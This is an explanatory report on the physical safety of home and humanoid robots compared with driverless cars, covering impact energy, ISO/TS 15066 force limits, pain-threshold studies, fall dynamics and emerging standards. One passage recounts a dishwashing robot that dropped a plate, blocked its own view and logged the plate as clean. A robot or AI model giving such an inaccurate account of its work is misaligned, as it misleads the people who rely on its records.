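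Scientific American exaggerates the contrast between robots' and cars' surroundings by comparing homes with highways. City streets are a fairer comparison, since driverless cars already cope with cyclists and roadworks there. But street traffic follows a published code that nearly everybody has learned, and homes have no equivalent. This seems a more important difference than the amount of clutter.

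### Miles of driving and hours of robot data

Waymo adds about 50 million miles every quarter to its driverless total of 271 million, according to El Español's *Waymo suma 50 millones de millas autónomas cada trimestre* (2026). If its cars average 25 miles per hour, that is 2 million hours a quarter. Gasgoo's *Embodied Intelligence Data, How Long Until Supply Is Sufficient?* (2026) puts the world's stock of high-quality embodied interaction data at 500,000 hours in early 2026, and gives 10 million hours as the minimum for training a general model. On these figures, Waymo's cars drive 500,000 hours in a little over three weeks.

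Tesla's total is far larger, with more than 27.5 billion km (about 17 billion miles) driven using its driver assistance by November, according to Sina Auto's *特斯拉：截至2026年11月，特斯拉辅助驾驶已陪伴全球车主行驶超275亿公里* (2026). A person supervised that driving, so the total is weak evidence of how the cars would perform alone. Tesla's robotaxis have covered only about 10 million miles, and even this figure may include supervised trips, according to Kothari's *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles* (2026).

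The robot figures are much less reliable. Physical Intelligence collected about 10,000 hours of robot data in a year for its first model, according to *How can we get enough data to train a robot GPT?* Another company, Generalist, now says it has more than half a million hours, which would match Gasgoo's worldwide total. But people wearing pincers on their hands recorded this data, according to *From folding boxes to fixing vacuums, GEN-1 robotics model hits 99% reliability* (2026), so it does not show robots at work. Koetsier (2026) reports in *Here’s A $32 Million Bet That Robots Don’t Need A Billion Dollars* that Figure AI has announced a billion-dollar data effort involving 16 million videos. There is no agreed way to convert videos into useful hours.

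Experts on an industry panel, which the Chinese business site 虎嗅 published as *拆解具身的100万小时* (2026), agreed that claims about needing a million hours can be neither verified nor refuted. One of them, 彭湃 of the robotics company 酷哇科技, said that 100 km on an empty road at midday may teach a model almost nothing, while a plastic bag at a market crossing in the morning rush may reveal that laser sensors and cameras give conflicting readings of soft obstacles. If only driving that teaches the model something counted, the totals for cars would be smaller too.

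A bigger difficulty is that driverless miles and hours of robot training data measure different things. Every driverless mile tests whether the car crashes, so IIHS could calculate crash rates. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) gives these as 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers. A robot's training data consists largely of people demonstrating tasks. Ten million more hours of it might produce a better robot, but would not show how often that robot injures people when it operates on its own.

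The data also contain few failures, although robots fail often. PAISI puts typical success rates in published research at 80% to 90% in controlled tests. Yet Sinha and colleagues find that data collection focuses on experts completing tasks successfully. Potter (2026) explains in *How to Train Your Robot* that this is because a model that learns by imitation needs examples of the task done correctly. One common source has been teleoperation, in which a person steers the robot by remote control, but only a fraction of the recordings are useful. A model trained on thousands of successful grasps has little information about how to respond when a mug starts to slip.

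Recording more failures can be difficult. Sinha and colleagues warn that collecting examples of dangerous situations may put people in danger. A robot's own records may also be wrong. In a dishwashing test that Levine describes, a robot dropped a plate, drove to a spot where its base blocked its view of the plate, and recorded that the plate was clean.

Some of this gap will close with time and money, since Waymo's project began in 2009 and large robot fleets are only now appearing. But hours of robot operation are harder to add together than miles of driving. Levine observes that an arm that welds cars all day gathers an enormous amount of data but learns little except how to weld cars. A model also needs some data from the particular robot it will run on, although skills transfer between robots. One of the company's arms folded a T-shirt without any T-shirt data from that type of arm, after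 the model had generated an image of what the next stage should look like.

### The case against

However, a robot is far less likely than a car to kill somebody by running into them. The kinetic energy of a moving body is ½*mv*², so a 1,500 kg car at 50 km/h (13.9 m/s) carries about 145 kJ. For a robot arm, the relevant mass is the effective mass, which is the mass a person would feel at the point of impact. An arm with an effective mass of 12 kg moving at 1 m/s carries 6 J, about 24,000 times less than the car. The car would carry the same energy at about 9 cm/s.

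A robot can also slow down and remain useful. At 0.25 m/s, the arm has less than 0.4 J of kinetic energy and can still fold laundry. A car at 10 km/h still has nearly 6 kJ and is too slow for most passengers.

Levine similarly argues that dropping something fragile is "a lot less bad than having a car hit somebody". He considers robot safety a hard problem, but thinks companies can still deploy robots by choosing tasks, places and hardware with milder risks. In a 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, he compared robots and cars to children. Parents may let a child wash dishes alone, but they would not put a teenager alone in a car to learn to drive. The child can correct most mistakes at the sink and learn from them.

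Levine co-founded a company that wants to deploy robots, so he has an interest in this argument, and one of his examples overstates what the robot did on its own. It made espresso for 13 hours and wiped up coffee grounds when it spilled them, but a person gave it a new instruction roughly every five minutes, including the instruction to clean up. Still, he is surely right about the dishes, and he doesn't extend the claim to homes in general, where he says "safety is a much bigger issue".

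Makers already restrict what robots do. Scientific American mentions Digit, a humanoid that carries totes in warehouses, and Figure AI's robots on assembly lines. These restrictions serve the same purpose as a self-driving car's operational design domain. A slow robot doing one task behind a fence is probably easier to make safe than a self-driving taxi in San Francisco.

However, the energy comparison covers only the harm that a robot's own motion can do. A robot that lays a cloth over a gas flame can start a fire while supplying almost none of the energy that does the damage. A 2 kW gas burner gives off 6 J every three milliseconds and matches the car's 145 kJ in a little over a minute. The 6 J figure also doesn't account for a knife in the gripper or the weight of a humanoid that loses its balance when it stops.

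Fences and narrow tasks have a different limitation, because they work by removing what makes the problem hard. Behind a fence, "keep away from people" is a workable rule again, and a single task gives engineers something definite to check. Someone who buys a robot to do whatever they ask will want neither restriction. Levine himself doubts that partial restrictions achieve much. In the 1990s, researchers hoped to make self-driving easy by putting magnetic sensors along highways, but this failed because of the 1% of cases when somebody stepped into the road or rubbish lay in the way. He expects partial restrictions to fail in the same way for robots anywhere outside a fully structured factory. He was talking about making robots work at all, but rare exceptions matter at least as much for safety.

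The claim that robots pose a harder problem than cars holds only for robots that do open-ended work near people. These robots are harder to specify because nobody can write down *F* when contact is part of the job and its limits change with the object, the moment and the household. They are also harder to verify, because proofs have to cover far more states and developers have no record comparable to cars' driverless miles. The evidence does not show that a robot is more deadly than a car, and the energy figures suggest it is less deadly, at least in direct impacts. There are too few data on robots working alone in homes to check this against actual injuries.

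| | Self-driving car | Household robot |
|---|---|---|
| Actions | About two continuous commands | Thirty or more joint commands, many of them linked |
| Contact | Avoids nearly all of it | Needs it for most tasks, within limits that vary by object |
| Rules | Traffic law and minimum distances | No shared code; many expectations go unspoken |
| Safe state | Usually stopped, preferably out of traffic | Depends on the robot and on what it is holding |
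| Typical harm | High-energy crash (145 kJ at 50 km/h) | Low-energy blow (about 6 J), breakage, or delayed harm such as fire |
| Evidence | Hundreds of millions of driverless miles, with crash reports | Roughly 500,000 hours of training data by Gasgoo's estimate, with few failures |

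## Injury by contact: force, speed and distance

A robot arm moving with 6 J of energy has far less than a moving car, but that alone doesn't determine the injury. The same movement might push somebody's hand aside, crush it against a worktop or drive a paring knife into it. When the arm hits a body part that is free to move, the force peaks within a fraction of a second and then falls as the body part moves away. If the body part is trapped against something, the arm keeps squeezing until it stops or backs off. An object held by the robot can concentrate the force on a tiny area, and it can also burn or scald.

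### Robot injuries at work

Factories provide most of the evidence on how often these injuries happen. Suresh, Konda and colleagues (2026), in *Robot-Related Workers' Compensation Claims in Ohio, 2001–2020*, found 1,076 claims. Contact with objects or equipment accounted for 623. Something struck the worker in 301 cases, the worker struck something in 165, and equipment caught or squeezed the worker in 144. Another 222 claims were for overexertion, such as lifting robot parts, and 114 were for falls, slips and trips. Most injuries were minor, typically cuts and bruises, and 917 workers missed at most a week of work. But six were left permanently unable to work, and one died.

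Collections of severe cases include amputations, fractures and deaths. *Robot-related injuries in the workplace* (2024) examined reports to the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) from 2015 to 2022 and found 77 robot accidents. In 54 of them, stationary robots caused 66 injuries, mainly finger amputations and fractures of the head and torso. Mobile robots caused the other 27 injuries, mostly broken legs and feet. *Robotics in the Workplace*, from the US National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health (NIOSH), counts 41 robot-related deaths from 1992 to 2017. The trade magazine ISHN attributes 78% of those deaths to a blow. OSHA's *Accident Search Results* lists a worker who died in February 2024 after a robot arm crushed their chest. In South Korea, *Critical Hazard Factors in the Risk Assessments of Industrial Robots* counted 369 accidents from 2009 to 2019, 355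 of them in manufacturing.

Injuries from purpose-built collaborative robots are hard to separate from the other Ohio claims. Suresh and colleagues classed 815 of the claims (75.7%) as collaborative, but that figure is not the share of injuries that such robots caused. They used "collaborative" for any shared task, including welding and handling materials, and judged each case from a description of one to three sentences. The specification for collaborative robots appeared only in 2016, near the end of the period. Only 336 claims clearly involved a robot outside a cage, and in 202 the robot had no power at the time.

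None of these sources gives a rate of injury per robot or per hour of work. Claims in Ohio fell by 51% over the twenty years while robots became more common, and Suresh and colleagues think better safety standards may have contributed. That is plausible, but a loss of factory jobs could also have reduced claims. All these figures come from workplaces, so they provide no estimate for homes.

### Stopping before contact

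A robot can protect people from its movement by stopping before it reaches them or by moving gently enough that a collision does little harm. ISO/TS 15066, the 2016 specification for collaborative industrial robots, calls the first method speed and separation monitoring and the second power and force limiting.

The first method resembles the following-distance rule for cars, except that the person may be walking towards the robot. Sensors measure the gap between them, and the robot must begin to stop when the gap shrinks to the protective distance

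*S* = *u*(*r* + *s*) + *vr* + *D* + *C* + *Z*.

Here

- *u* is the speed of the person and *v* the speed of the robot;
- *r* is the time the system takes to react and *s* the time the robot then takes to stop;
- *D* is the distance the robot covers while it brakes;
- *C* is the intrusion allowance, or how far a hand or foot can reach into the monitored area before the sensors detect it;
- *Z* is the possible error in the measured positions of the person and the robot.

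Suppose a person walks briskly at 1.6 m/s towards an arm moving at 0.5 m/s. The system reacts in 0.1 s, the arm stops in another 0.3 s, and *C* and *Z* together add 0.2 m. The person covers 1.6 × 0.4 = 0.64 m before the arm stops. The arm covers 0.05 m during the reaction time and, if it brakes evenly, 0.075 m while stopping. Including the 0.2 m, the total is about 0.97 m.

The person's walking accounts for two-thirds of that distance, so the time until the robot stops matters more than how far the robot moves. If a slower vision system takes 0.5 s to detect the person, the distance grows to 1.8 m. Halving the arm's speed cuts it to 0.64 m, mainly because a slower arm stops sooner. For a child running at 3 m/s, the distance would be 1.5 m, and the child might still run into the stopped arm, because the formula only ensures that the robot isn't moving when they meet.

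Keeping a metre of clearance from people is often practical in a factory, but a robot that did this in a small kitchen would stand still for most of the time that anybody else was cooking. *A General Safety Framework for Autonomous Manipulation in Human Environments* (2024) reports that most versions of power and force limiting are designed as if contact were always possible, so the robot moves slowly even when everyone is far away. Some researchers therefore switch between the two methods, letting the robot move fast at a distance and limiting its force close up.

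### How fast an arm may hit someone

Power and force limiting derives a speed limit from the largest force that a body part should take. Zanella, Califano and Stramigioli (2026), in *Physical Human-Robot Interaction*, set out the derivation behind ISO/TS 15066. Here *F* is a force and *μ* is a mass, whereas earlier sections used them for the forbidden states and friction.

A robot with effective mass *M* moves at speed *v* and hits a body part with effective mass *m* that is at rest but free to move. The tissue between them acts like a spring of stiffness *k*. As it compresses, the robot slows down and the body part speeds up until both move at the same speed *w*. Momentum is conserved, so

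*Mv* = (*M* + *m*)*w*.

At that moment the tissue is at its most compressed and the force is at its peak. The kinetic energy that the two bodies have lost is

½*Mv*² − ½(*M* + *m*)*w*² = ½*μv*², where *μ* = *Mm* / (*M* + *m*).

The quantity *μ* is called the reduced mass, and it is always smaller than either of the two masses. The lost energy is now in the compressed tissue. A spring that pushes back with force *F* stores *F*² / (2*k*), so

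½*μv*² = *F*² / (2*k*), which gives *v* = *F* / √(*μk*).

If *F* is the force limit for a body part, *v* is the highest speed at which the robot may hit it.

*Safe Physical Human-Robot Interaction through Variable Impedance Control based on ISO/TS 15066* (Ghanbarzadeh and Najafi, 2023) reproduces the specification's values for twelve body regions. The specification estimates a robot's effective mass by adding the mass of everything it carries to half the mass of its moving parts. An arm with 20 kg of moving parts and a 2 kg pan therefore counts as 12 kg. The table applies the formula to this arm.

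| | Hand | Chest | Face |
|---|---|---|---|
| Force limit, sustained contact | 140 N | 140 N | 65 N |
| Stiffness | 75 N/mm | 25 N/mm | 75 N/mm |
| Effective mass of the body part | 0.6 kg | 40 kg | 4.4 kg |
| Speed limit from the sustained force limit | 0.68 m/s | 0.29 m/s | 0.13 m/s |
| Speed limit for a brief impact | 1.35 m/s | 0.58 m/s | 0.13 m/s |
| Speed limit if the body part is trapped | 0.15 m/s | 0.26 m/s | 0.07 m/s |

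A robot arm may hit a person's hand more than twice as fast as the chest, because the hand is so light that the blow pushes it away. The reduced mass of the robot and the body part is 0.57 kg for the hand and 9.2 kg for the chest. This difference outweighs the softness of the chest, which has the same force limit as the hand but is three times softer and would otherwise allow a faster impact.

For contacts shorter than half a second, the specification allows twice the force, except on the skull and face. That doubles the speed limits for the hand and chest. An arm can still fold laundry at 0.25 m/s, which is within both limits but almost twice the limit for the face. If the elbow from the kitchen example hit somebody's face at 1 m/s, the formula would give a peak force of about 490 N, more than seven times the force limit for the face.

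The hand loses its advantage when it is flat on a worktop and can't move away. In the formula, *m* becomes infinite and *μ* rises to the robot's full 12 kg, so the speed limit falls to 0.15 m/s. Zanella and colleagues point out that ISO/TS 15066 doesn't make this correction. For contacts that may trap somebody, it uses the lower force limit but still calculates as if the body part could move away, which gives 0.68 m/s for the hand. At that speed, the arm would press a trapped hand with about 640 N, not counting any push from its motors. This seems the most serious flaw in the method, because fingers are likely to get trapped around drawers and worktops.

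A robot's safe speed also depends on which part of the body it might hit. Zanella and colleagues calculated limits for the Franka Emika Panda, a light research arm. The limits for brief impacts averaged 2.2 m/s for the hands and 0.22 m/s for the face. A robot that can't distinguish hands from faces has to stay within the limit for faces. Under the specification's estimate of the Panda's mass, that limit is 0.15 m/s, or 0.10 m/s if somebody could be trapped. Reliable tracking would let the arm move more than ten times as fast near most of the body, but a tracking error could then cause it to hit a face at a speed meant for a hand.

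### The pain studies behind the limits

ISO/TS 15066 does not allow even slight injuries, and it sets its limits at the point where pressure starts to hurt. Some of these limits come from the University of Mainz, where researchers pressed a small square of metal against 29 places on the bodies of 100 healthy adults. They pressed slowly, so the results apply to sustained contact. *A Statistical Model to Determine Biomechanical Limits for Physically Safe Interactions* (Behrens, Pliske and colleagues, 2022) describes most of the other limits as preliminary, because the committee estimated them from the literature.

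Behrens and colleagues tested 112 people of working age at 28 places on the body. For pinching, an operator turned a crank that pushed a rod against the skin until the person felt slight pain and released the rod with a switch. For impacts, a pendulum hit the same place a little faster each time until the person said stop. The participants wore sleep masks and listened to nature sounds so that they wouldn't tense up before a blow. Physicians ruled out tests on the neck muscle because of the nerves there, so the researchers estimated its limit from measurements at the temple.

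The force at which pain began varied widely from person to person. When a blunt disc pinched the temple, pain began at 48 N on average, with a standard deviation of 46 N. On the back of the hand, the figures were 114 N and 50 N. Women had lower thresholds than men at many of the places tested. *Assessment of Pain Onset and Maximum Bearable Pain Thresholds* tested 40 men at 29 places on the body and found that the average force at which pain began ranged from 24 N to 107 N, depending on the place.

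A single limit therefore requires a decision about whom to protect. Behrens and colleagues propose the 75th percentile for a workforce that is 70% male, the same percentile used for the Mainz values. At that force, about three in four people would already feel at least slight pain. There is still a safety margin before injury, because bruises and swelling seem to begin at about three times the force at which pain starts. That factor comes from very few experiments, and only one pilot study had looked at the onset of injury in several people.

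The proposed limits for the hand are close to the existing ones, at 150 N for pinching and 250 N for an impact on the back of the hand. The limits for the chest muscle are less than half the existing ones, at 60 N for pinching and 110 N for an impact, instead of 140 N and 280 N. The 110 N limit would lower the maximum speed at which the 12 kg arm could hit a chest from 0.58 m/s to 0.23 m/s.

### Too strict or too lenient

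Robot researchers more often complain that the limits are too strict. *Energy Tank-based Control Framework for Satisfying the ISO/TS 15066 Constraint* (2023) calls the resulting speeds "severely conservative", largely because counting half the robot's moving mass often overestimates the mass a person feels on impact. That mass depends on the arm's pose and the direction of the blow. Zanella and colleagues agree that the estimate is usually too high, but find it too low in some poses, so the calculated speed is not always safe.

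The *Energy Tank* paper also objects that the specification treats every collision as fully inelastic, with no energy returned in a rebound. Zanella and colleagues answer convincingly that the force peaks when the tissue is most compressed, before any rebound, so the rebound cannot change the limit.

A more basic problem is that researchers disagree on the pain thresholds themselves. For the abdomen, the Mainz study gave a pressure of 335 N/cm² at the 90th percentile, while Behrens and colleagues measured 49 N/cm² with the same metal square. On average, the Mainz pressures were almost three times as high. Behrens and colleagues had only 11 people in this comparison, but they also found that the Mainz pressure for the abdomen didn't fit the force of 36 N that the Mainz team had reported for the same spot. *Assessment of pressure pain thresholds in collisions with collaborative robots* (Park,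 Han and colleagues, 2019) tested 90 Korean men and got results much closer to those of Behrens and colleagues. The Mainz pressures therefore look too high. *Evaluation of force pain thresholds to ensure collision safety*, which tested impacts on 37 people, attributes the differences between studies to how they applied the force.

A larger contact area may not always let a robot press harder without causing pain. In *The influence of contact body size on superficial and deep tissue pain*, Lucas, Behrens and colleagues (2026) pressed three metal squares against the arms of 11 men. Just above the elbow, pain began at 20 N with a 7 mm square, 64 N with a 14 mm square and 32 N with a 24 mm square. The medium square needed the most force to cause pain at all six places they tested. They have no firm explanation, and 11 men are too few to settle the matter. Zanella and colleagues reason that doubling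 the area halves the pressure, so a robot with twice the contact area can move twice as fast. Given these results, a designer shouldn't count on padding to raise the speed limit in proportion to its area.

*ISO/TS 15066: How Different Interpretations Affect Risk Assessment* (2022) found that the specification distinguishes brief from sustained contact both by how long the force lasts and by whether the body part can move away. A short blow to a trapped hand is brief by the first test but sustained by the second, so two engineers could apply limits that differ by a factor of two.

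### The 2025 edition of ISO 10218

ISO 10218 is the main safety standard for industrial robots. Part 1 covers the robot, and Part 2 covers its use, including the tools, workpieces and surrounding cell. The Robot Report's *ISO 10218 industrial robot safety standard receives major overhaul* (2025) describes the new edition, which replaced the 2011 edition after nearly eight years of work. The new edition explicitly states functional safety requirements that the old one only implied, and adds guidance on grippers and other tools and requirements for cybersecurity. According to Universal Robots' *Safer, Clearer, and More Explicit*, Part 1 now requires more than twenty safety functions, up from a few. The standards body ANSI lists two new classes of robot, with a test of the maximum force for Class I.

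The new edition also absorbed the requirements of ISO/TS 15066. Zanella and colleagues report that the force and pressure limits in ISO/TS 15066 moved unchanged into Annex M of Part 2. Criticisms of the old limits therefore apply to the new standard as well. Universal Robots still expects ISO/TS 15066 to become a standard in its own right.

Perhaps the most useful change is that the term "collaborative" now applies only to an application, not to a robot. A light, rounded arm may be safe when handing over sponges but dangerous when holding a screwdriver, so a maker can't ensure safe use just by selling a "collaborative robot".

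ISO 10218 doesn't cover household robots. The scope of Part 2 (ISO, 2025) excludes consumer products, healthcare, service robots that the public can reach, and the lifting of people. It also excludes hazards from the movement of a mobile base and from loads such as molten metal or acid. A maker can still use the formulas for a kitchen robot, but complying with the standard wouldn't show that the robot is safe in a kitchen.

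### Knives and hot pans

The force limits assume fairly blunt contact. According to Behrens and colleagues, ISO/TS 15066 doesn't allow sharp shapes on the surface of a collaborative robot, but a kitchen robot has to hold a knife to chop vegetables.

If the tip of the knife has an area of 1 mm² and presses on somebody's chest with 10 N, the force is a fourteenth of the chest's limit, but the pressure is 1,000 N/cm², about fourteen times the limit that Behrens and colleagues propose for an impact there. Staying within their limit would restrict the force to 0.7 N and the speed of the 12 kg arm to 1.5 mm/s. Even this speed isn't a reliable limit, because the spring model no longer applies once a blade cuts the skin. In practice, the robot has to keep its distance from people while it holds a knife, point the blade away from them or use a guarded cutter.

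A hot pan can burn someone who only brushes against it, so no force limit makes it safe to touch. Keeping a distance helps, but a protective stop can also cause harm. An arm that brakes from 0.5 m/s in 0.3 s decelerates at 1.7 m/s². If it is carrying a pan of hot oil 28 cm across, that is enough to tilt the oil's surface by about 10 degrees and raise it 2.4 cm at one edge, before any sloshing. Oil could spill from a shallow pan onto the person the stop was meant to protect. The robot needs to brake more gently, which requires a longer protective distance, or carry the pan only when nobody is near.

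### Faces, children and frail people

The face has the strictest limits, but even these may not be strict enough. Behrens and colleagues tested three places on the front and sides of the head (the forehead, the temple and the chewing muscle), and they warn that each result applies only to the spot tested. They give no limit for the eyes or the front of the throat. A robot that guesses the body part from height alone could also apply the wrong limit, because a robot arm that passes an adult at waist level may pass a small child at eye level.

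None of these studies tested children, and their participants were healthy. Lucas and colleagues excluded anyone with past injuries or other illnesses, and they note that older people generally have lower pain thresholds. Testing only healthy adults is reasonable for a factory workforce, but a household robot may work around toddlers and older people with brittle bones. Those bones could break at a force that would only bruise a healthy worker, so the threefold margin between pain and injury may not apply to people who have them.

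She could also fall without feeling any pain from the push. Suppose she weighs 60 kg and stands with her centre of gravity 10 cm in front of her heels. A steady push on the chest, 1.2 m above the floor, tips her backwards once it exceeds 60 × 9.8 × 0.1 / 1.2 = 49 N, unless she steps back in time. The limit for sustained force on the chest is almost three times as high. A young worker would step back, which is probably why a limit based on pain works fairly well in factories.

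### When contact is the job

A care robot that lifts a patient out of bed must stay in contact with them throughout the lift. If the patient weighs 60 kg and the robot puts one arm under the back and the other under the thighs, each arm carries about 294 N. This ordinary lift would exceed the sustained limits in ISO/TS 15066, which are 210 N for the back and 220 N for the thighs. But if each arm supports the body over 500 cm², the average pressure is only 0.6 N/cm², far below any pain threshold in the studies.

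Neither number measures what is likely to hurt the patient. Zanella and colleagues observe that long or repeated contact can strain muscles and joints in ways that collision limits don't address, and that this risk has received little attention in current standards. The robot might twist a stiff shoulder, or drag fragile skin across its arm, without exceeding a pressure limit. A maker would need separate limits for how far each of the patient's joints may bend, how the load spreads and how long it lasts.

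The usual responses to danger don't work when a robot is lifting a patient. If the robot freezes halfway, it leaves the patient hanging in the air, and if it loosens its grip to reduce the force, it may drop them.

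## Falling, balance and the missing safe stop

A robot on two legs has a similar problem even when its arms are empty, because it has to keep working to stay upright. On a factory arm bolted to the floor, an emergency stop can cut power to the motors while brakes clamp the joints, so the arm holds its pose indefinitely. IEC 60204-1, a standard for the electrical equipment of machines, calls this a category 0 stop. In a category 1 stop, the motors lose power only after the machine has come to rest, and in a category 2 stop, the power stays on.

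A category 0 stop can make a walking robot fall. At every step, the robot's centre of mass moves past the supporting foot, and the other foot has to land in time to prevent a fall. If the stop comes mid-step, the robot collapses if its joints go limp and topples if they lock. Prather and Keller (2025), in *A Pathway Study for Future Humanoid Standards*, a report by a study group of the engineering association IEEE, warn that engineers must generally assume a locked pose is unstable. Nathan Bivans of FORT Robotics, which sells safety equipment for robots, argues in Machine Design's *Beyond the Collision* that the fall may be more dangerous than whatever prompted the stop.

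A simple model shows what a walking robot needs in order to stop. Treat the robot as a point mass that stays at height *h* above the floor, and let *x* be the horizontal distance from the mass to the foot. Gravity accelerates the mass away from the foot at *gx*/*h*. A robot moving at speed *v* comes to rest directly above its foot if

½*v*² = ½(*g*/*h*)*x*², which gives *x* = *v*√(*h*/*g*).

For *h* = 0.9 m, √(*h*/*g*) is 0.30 s, so the robot must put a foot 30 cm ahead of its centre of mass at 1 m/s, or 15 cm ahead at 0.5 m/s. If it loses power in mid-step, the foot doesn't reach that point. An uncorrected lean grows by a factor of about 2.7 in the same 0.30 s.

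A car that loses engine power can still brake to a stop, which turns its kinetic energy into heat. A robot standing still has no kinetic energy either, but its weight is high above the floor and can still fall.

This leaves two ways to stop the robot in an emergency. It can balance on the spot, which is quick but relies on the motors, sensors and software that may have caused the emergency. This is also a category 2 stop, which IEC 60204-1 doesn't allow as an emergency stop. Or the robot can sit or kneel before it cuts the power, which is a category 1 stop. This takes longer, and Prather and Keller point out that the movements it requires, such as swinging an arm for balance, could create new dangers. Most safety standards don't allow a stop to create new dangers.

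### From a stumble to the floor

Rodney Brooks (2025), in *Why Today’s Humanoids Won’t Learn Dexterity*, explains how a walking robot can injure people when it loses its balance. Brooks built humanoids at MIT and later founded Rethink Robotics, which sold thousands of them. When the robot becomes unstable, powerful electric motors add a lot of energy to its legs to correct the error. If the correction works, the legs push against the ground and remove the extra energy over the next few hundred milliseconds. If it fails, the metal legs may leave the ground and swing freely with that energy, hitting anyone in the way.

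Then the body lands. A 70 kg robot whose centre of mass drops 0.9 m releases

*mgh* = 70 × 9.8 × 0.9 ≈ 620 J,

not counting what the motors added. That is about 100 times the energy of the 6 J arm in the earlier examples. A 1,500 kg car carries the same energy at 3.3 km/h, a slow walking pace.

Prather and Keller give the average humanoid's height as 163 cm and its weight as 66 kg. If a robot of that height topples rigidly and its mass is spread evenly, its head hits the floor at about 7 m/s (√(3*gL*), where *L* is its height). Contact limits that allow a 12 kg arm to touch a face at 0.13 m/s are little use against a fall this fast. From a lean of five degrees, the fall takes a little over a second. An alert adult might step back in that time, but a toddler or someone facing the stove probably would not.

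A humanoid that falls on someone remains dangerous after the impact. Nearly all humanoids have a shell of metal, carbon fibre or hard plastic. A 66 kg robot can press on the person underneath with up to 650 N, and it can't get up if it has lost power.

A controlled descent has to absorb the same 620 J gradually. Over two seconds, that averages 310 W, about the power of a kitchen blender, so absorbing the energy is probably easier than keeping the body balanced on the way down.

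### How the danger grows with size

Brooks argues that a full-sized humanoid is much more dangerous than a small one, which people who have stood next to a small one may not expect. If every length of a robot grows by a factor *s*, its mass grows by *s*³, and Brooks concludes that the energy it needs for balance does too. A robot 50% taller would need 3.4 times as much energy, and one twice as tall eight times as much. Brooks advises people to stay at least 3 m away from a full-sized walking robot.

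Brooks derives the cube from *F* = *ma*, which gives a force rather than an energy. The cube is right for kinetic energy if the limbs of both robots move at the same speed, because ½*mv*² then grows only with the mass. But it underestimates the energy of a fall, *mgh*, which grows as *s*⁴ because the centre of mass of a taller robot also drops farther. Doubling the height multiplies that energy by 16. A half-sized copy of the 70 kg robot would weigh 8.75 kg and release 39 J in a fall, compared with 620 J for the original.

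Makers could avoid some of this by building larger robots from proportionally lighter parts, but one comparison suggests that they haven't. Unitree's G1, a popular small humanoid, is about 1.32 m tall and weighs about 35 kg. Scaling it up to 1.63 m by the cube rule gives 66 kg, which matches the average weight that Prather and Keller report, though a single match could be a coincidence. Even the G1 would release roughly 250 J in a fall, so small humanoids can also harm a child. Other humanoids are much heavier, with some approaching 200 pounds (91 kg) according to Humanoid.guide's *Humanoid safety risks draw scrutiny as robots get heavier*.

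Brooks doesn't derive the 3 m figure, but it is easy to check roughly. The *POSITRON Whitepaper* from Synapticon, which sells robot safety technology, adds a "fall zone" to the usual protective distance to cover the area that a falling robot sweeps. A robot 1.63 m tall can land on somebody about that far from its feet. Adding this to the 0.97 m protective distance calculated earlier for an arm gives 2.6 m. If a controlled stop takes 1 s instead of 0.3 s, the total rises to 3.9 m, mostly because the person keeps walking towards the robot during the stop. So 3 m is a sensible rule of thumb, though it would keep people out of most kitchens while the robot was standing.

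Brooks's present company makes wheeled warehouse robots, which compete with walking ones, so Brooks has an interest in the argument. Wheels help with balance, but a wheeled robot can still tip over. If its centre of mass is 0.9 m high and its base extends 0.25 m in front of that point, braking harder than about 2.7 m/s² begins to tip it forward. Designers can prevent this with a wider base or gentler braking. A wheeled robot also stays upright when its power fails, but it generally can't climb stairs.

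### What makers have shown since

In the comments under Brooks's essay, a reader asked about Digit, the humanoid made by Agility Robotics. Brooks replied that a Digit had once fallen over uncomfortably close by, and that he had not dared to go near a walking one since. Another commenter, who referred to Agility as "we", explained that older versions stored energy in fibreglass springs, while newer ones imitate the springs with their motors. The commenter did not dispute the physics of falling, but said that walls around a robot are normal in industry and called a 24-month plan to bring Digit out from behind them conservative.

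A safety device can itself cause a robot to fall. According to Agility Robotics' *Built for the Real World*, the third generation of its robot Digit at first had only a remote emergency stop. Agility then added a safety controller outside the robot, but if communication with it failed, Digit fell over. The company later put a safety computer on board and introduced a category 1 stop, which brings Digit to a controlled stop before the power goes off, even if it loses contact. Agility still didn't consider this enough to protect people nearby, so it kept Digit behind barriers.

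In May 2025, Melonee Wise, then Agility's chief product officer, told a trade show that there were "zero 'cooperatively safe' humanoid robots" (Tech Briefs, 2025). Wise meant robots that can share a space with people as long as robot and person don't handle the same object. In September 2026, Agility unveiled Digit 5, which it designed for this purpose. Claims Journal's *Agility Unveils Humanoid That Can Work Safely Alongside People* (2026) reports that the robot detects people nearby and can stop or sit down to avoid a collision. Tangermann (2026), in *Scientists Create New Humanoid Robot That Flinches in Fear*, describes it dropping to its knees when somebody comes round a corner.

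Kneeling is the right kind of response because it lowers the centre of mass before anyone is within reach. But a demonstration with a healthy robot doesn't show what happens if a knee motor fails, the battery cuts out or somebody bumps into the robot halfway down. Digit 5 also comes with a handheld stop button from FORT Robotics and will ship in 2027, according to *Agility Robotics Wants To Make 500 Humanoid Robots Safe, Not Just One* (Koetsier, 2026). That date would fit the 24-month plan.

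Agility's robots have worked more than 65,000 hours for customers. The earlier models worked behind barriers, so their hours are weak evidence of how safe a robot is with people beside it. The number of falls per thousand hours, and how many of those falls happened during a stop, would be more useful.

### Why balance is hard to certify

Keeping a robot from bumping into people is roughly a solved problem for a fixed arm, apart from the disputes over pain limits, but not for a robot that can fall on somebody. Some writers on AI safety regard it as solved for robots in general, and think that researchers should concentrate on the model's decisions instead. The two problems are also harder to separate in walking robots, because companies seem to have added reinforcement learning to their balance controllers, according to Brooks. If so, a learned model helps to decide where the foot goes.

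Engineers usually rate a safety function by how often its hardware fails dangerously. For the most critical functions of an industrial robot, ISO 10218 typically requires Performance Level d, which means less than one dangerous failure in a million hours. Prather and Keller argue that this measure doesn't suit balance, because a robot can fall when nothing has broken. If people jostle a robot ten times a day and it stays upright 99.9% of those times, it will fall about once every hundred days, even with no hardware failures.

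Car makers already use ISO 21448 for failures of this kind, and Prather and Keller recommend that robot makers analyse balance in the same way. But in September 2025 they found no standard test of how well a humanoid's balance functions protect people, so there was no agreed way to check a maker's claim of 99.9%.

### ISO 25785-1

The first international safety standard for such robots, ISO 25785-1, is still a draft. ISO describes it as covering industrial mobile robots with "actively controlled stability", meaning robots that need active control to stay balanced and could become unstable without power. It applies to robots with any number of legs or wheels, so it may also cover four-legged robots and those that balance on two wheels. A planned second part will cover how companies integrate these robots into a particular workplace.

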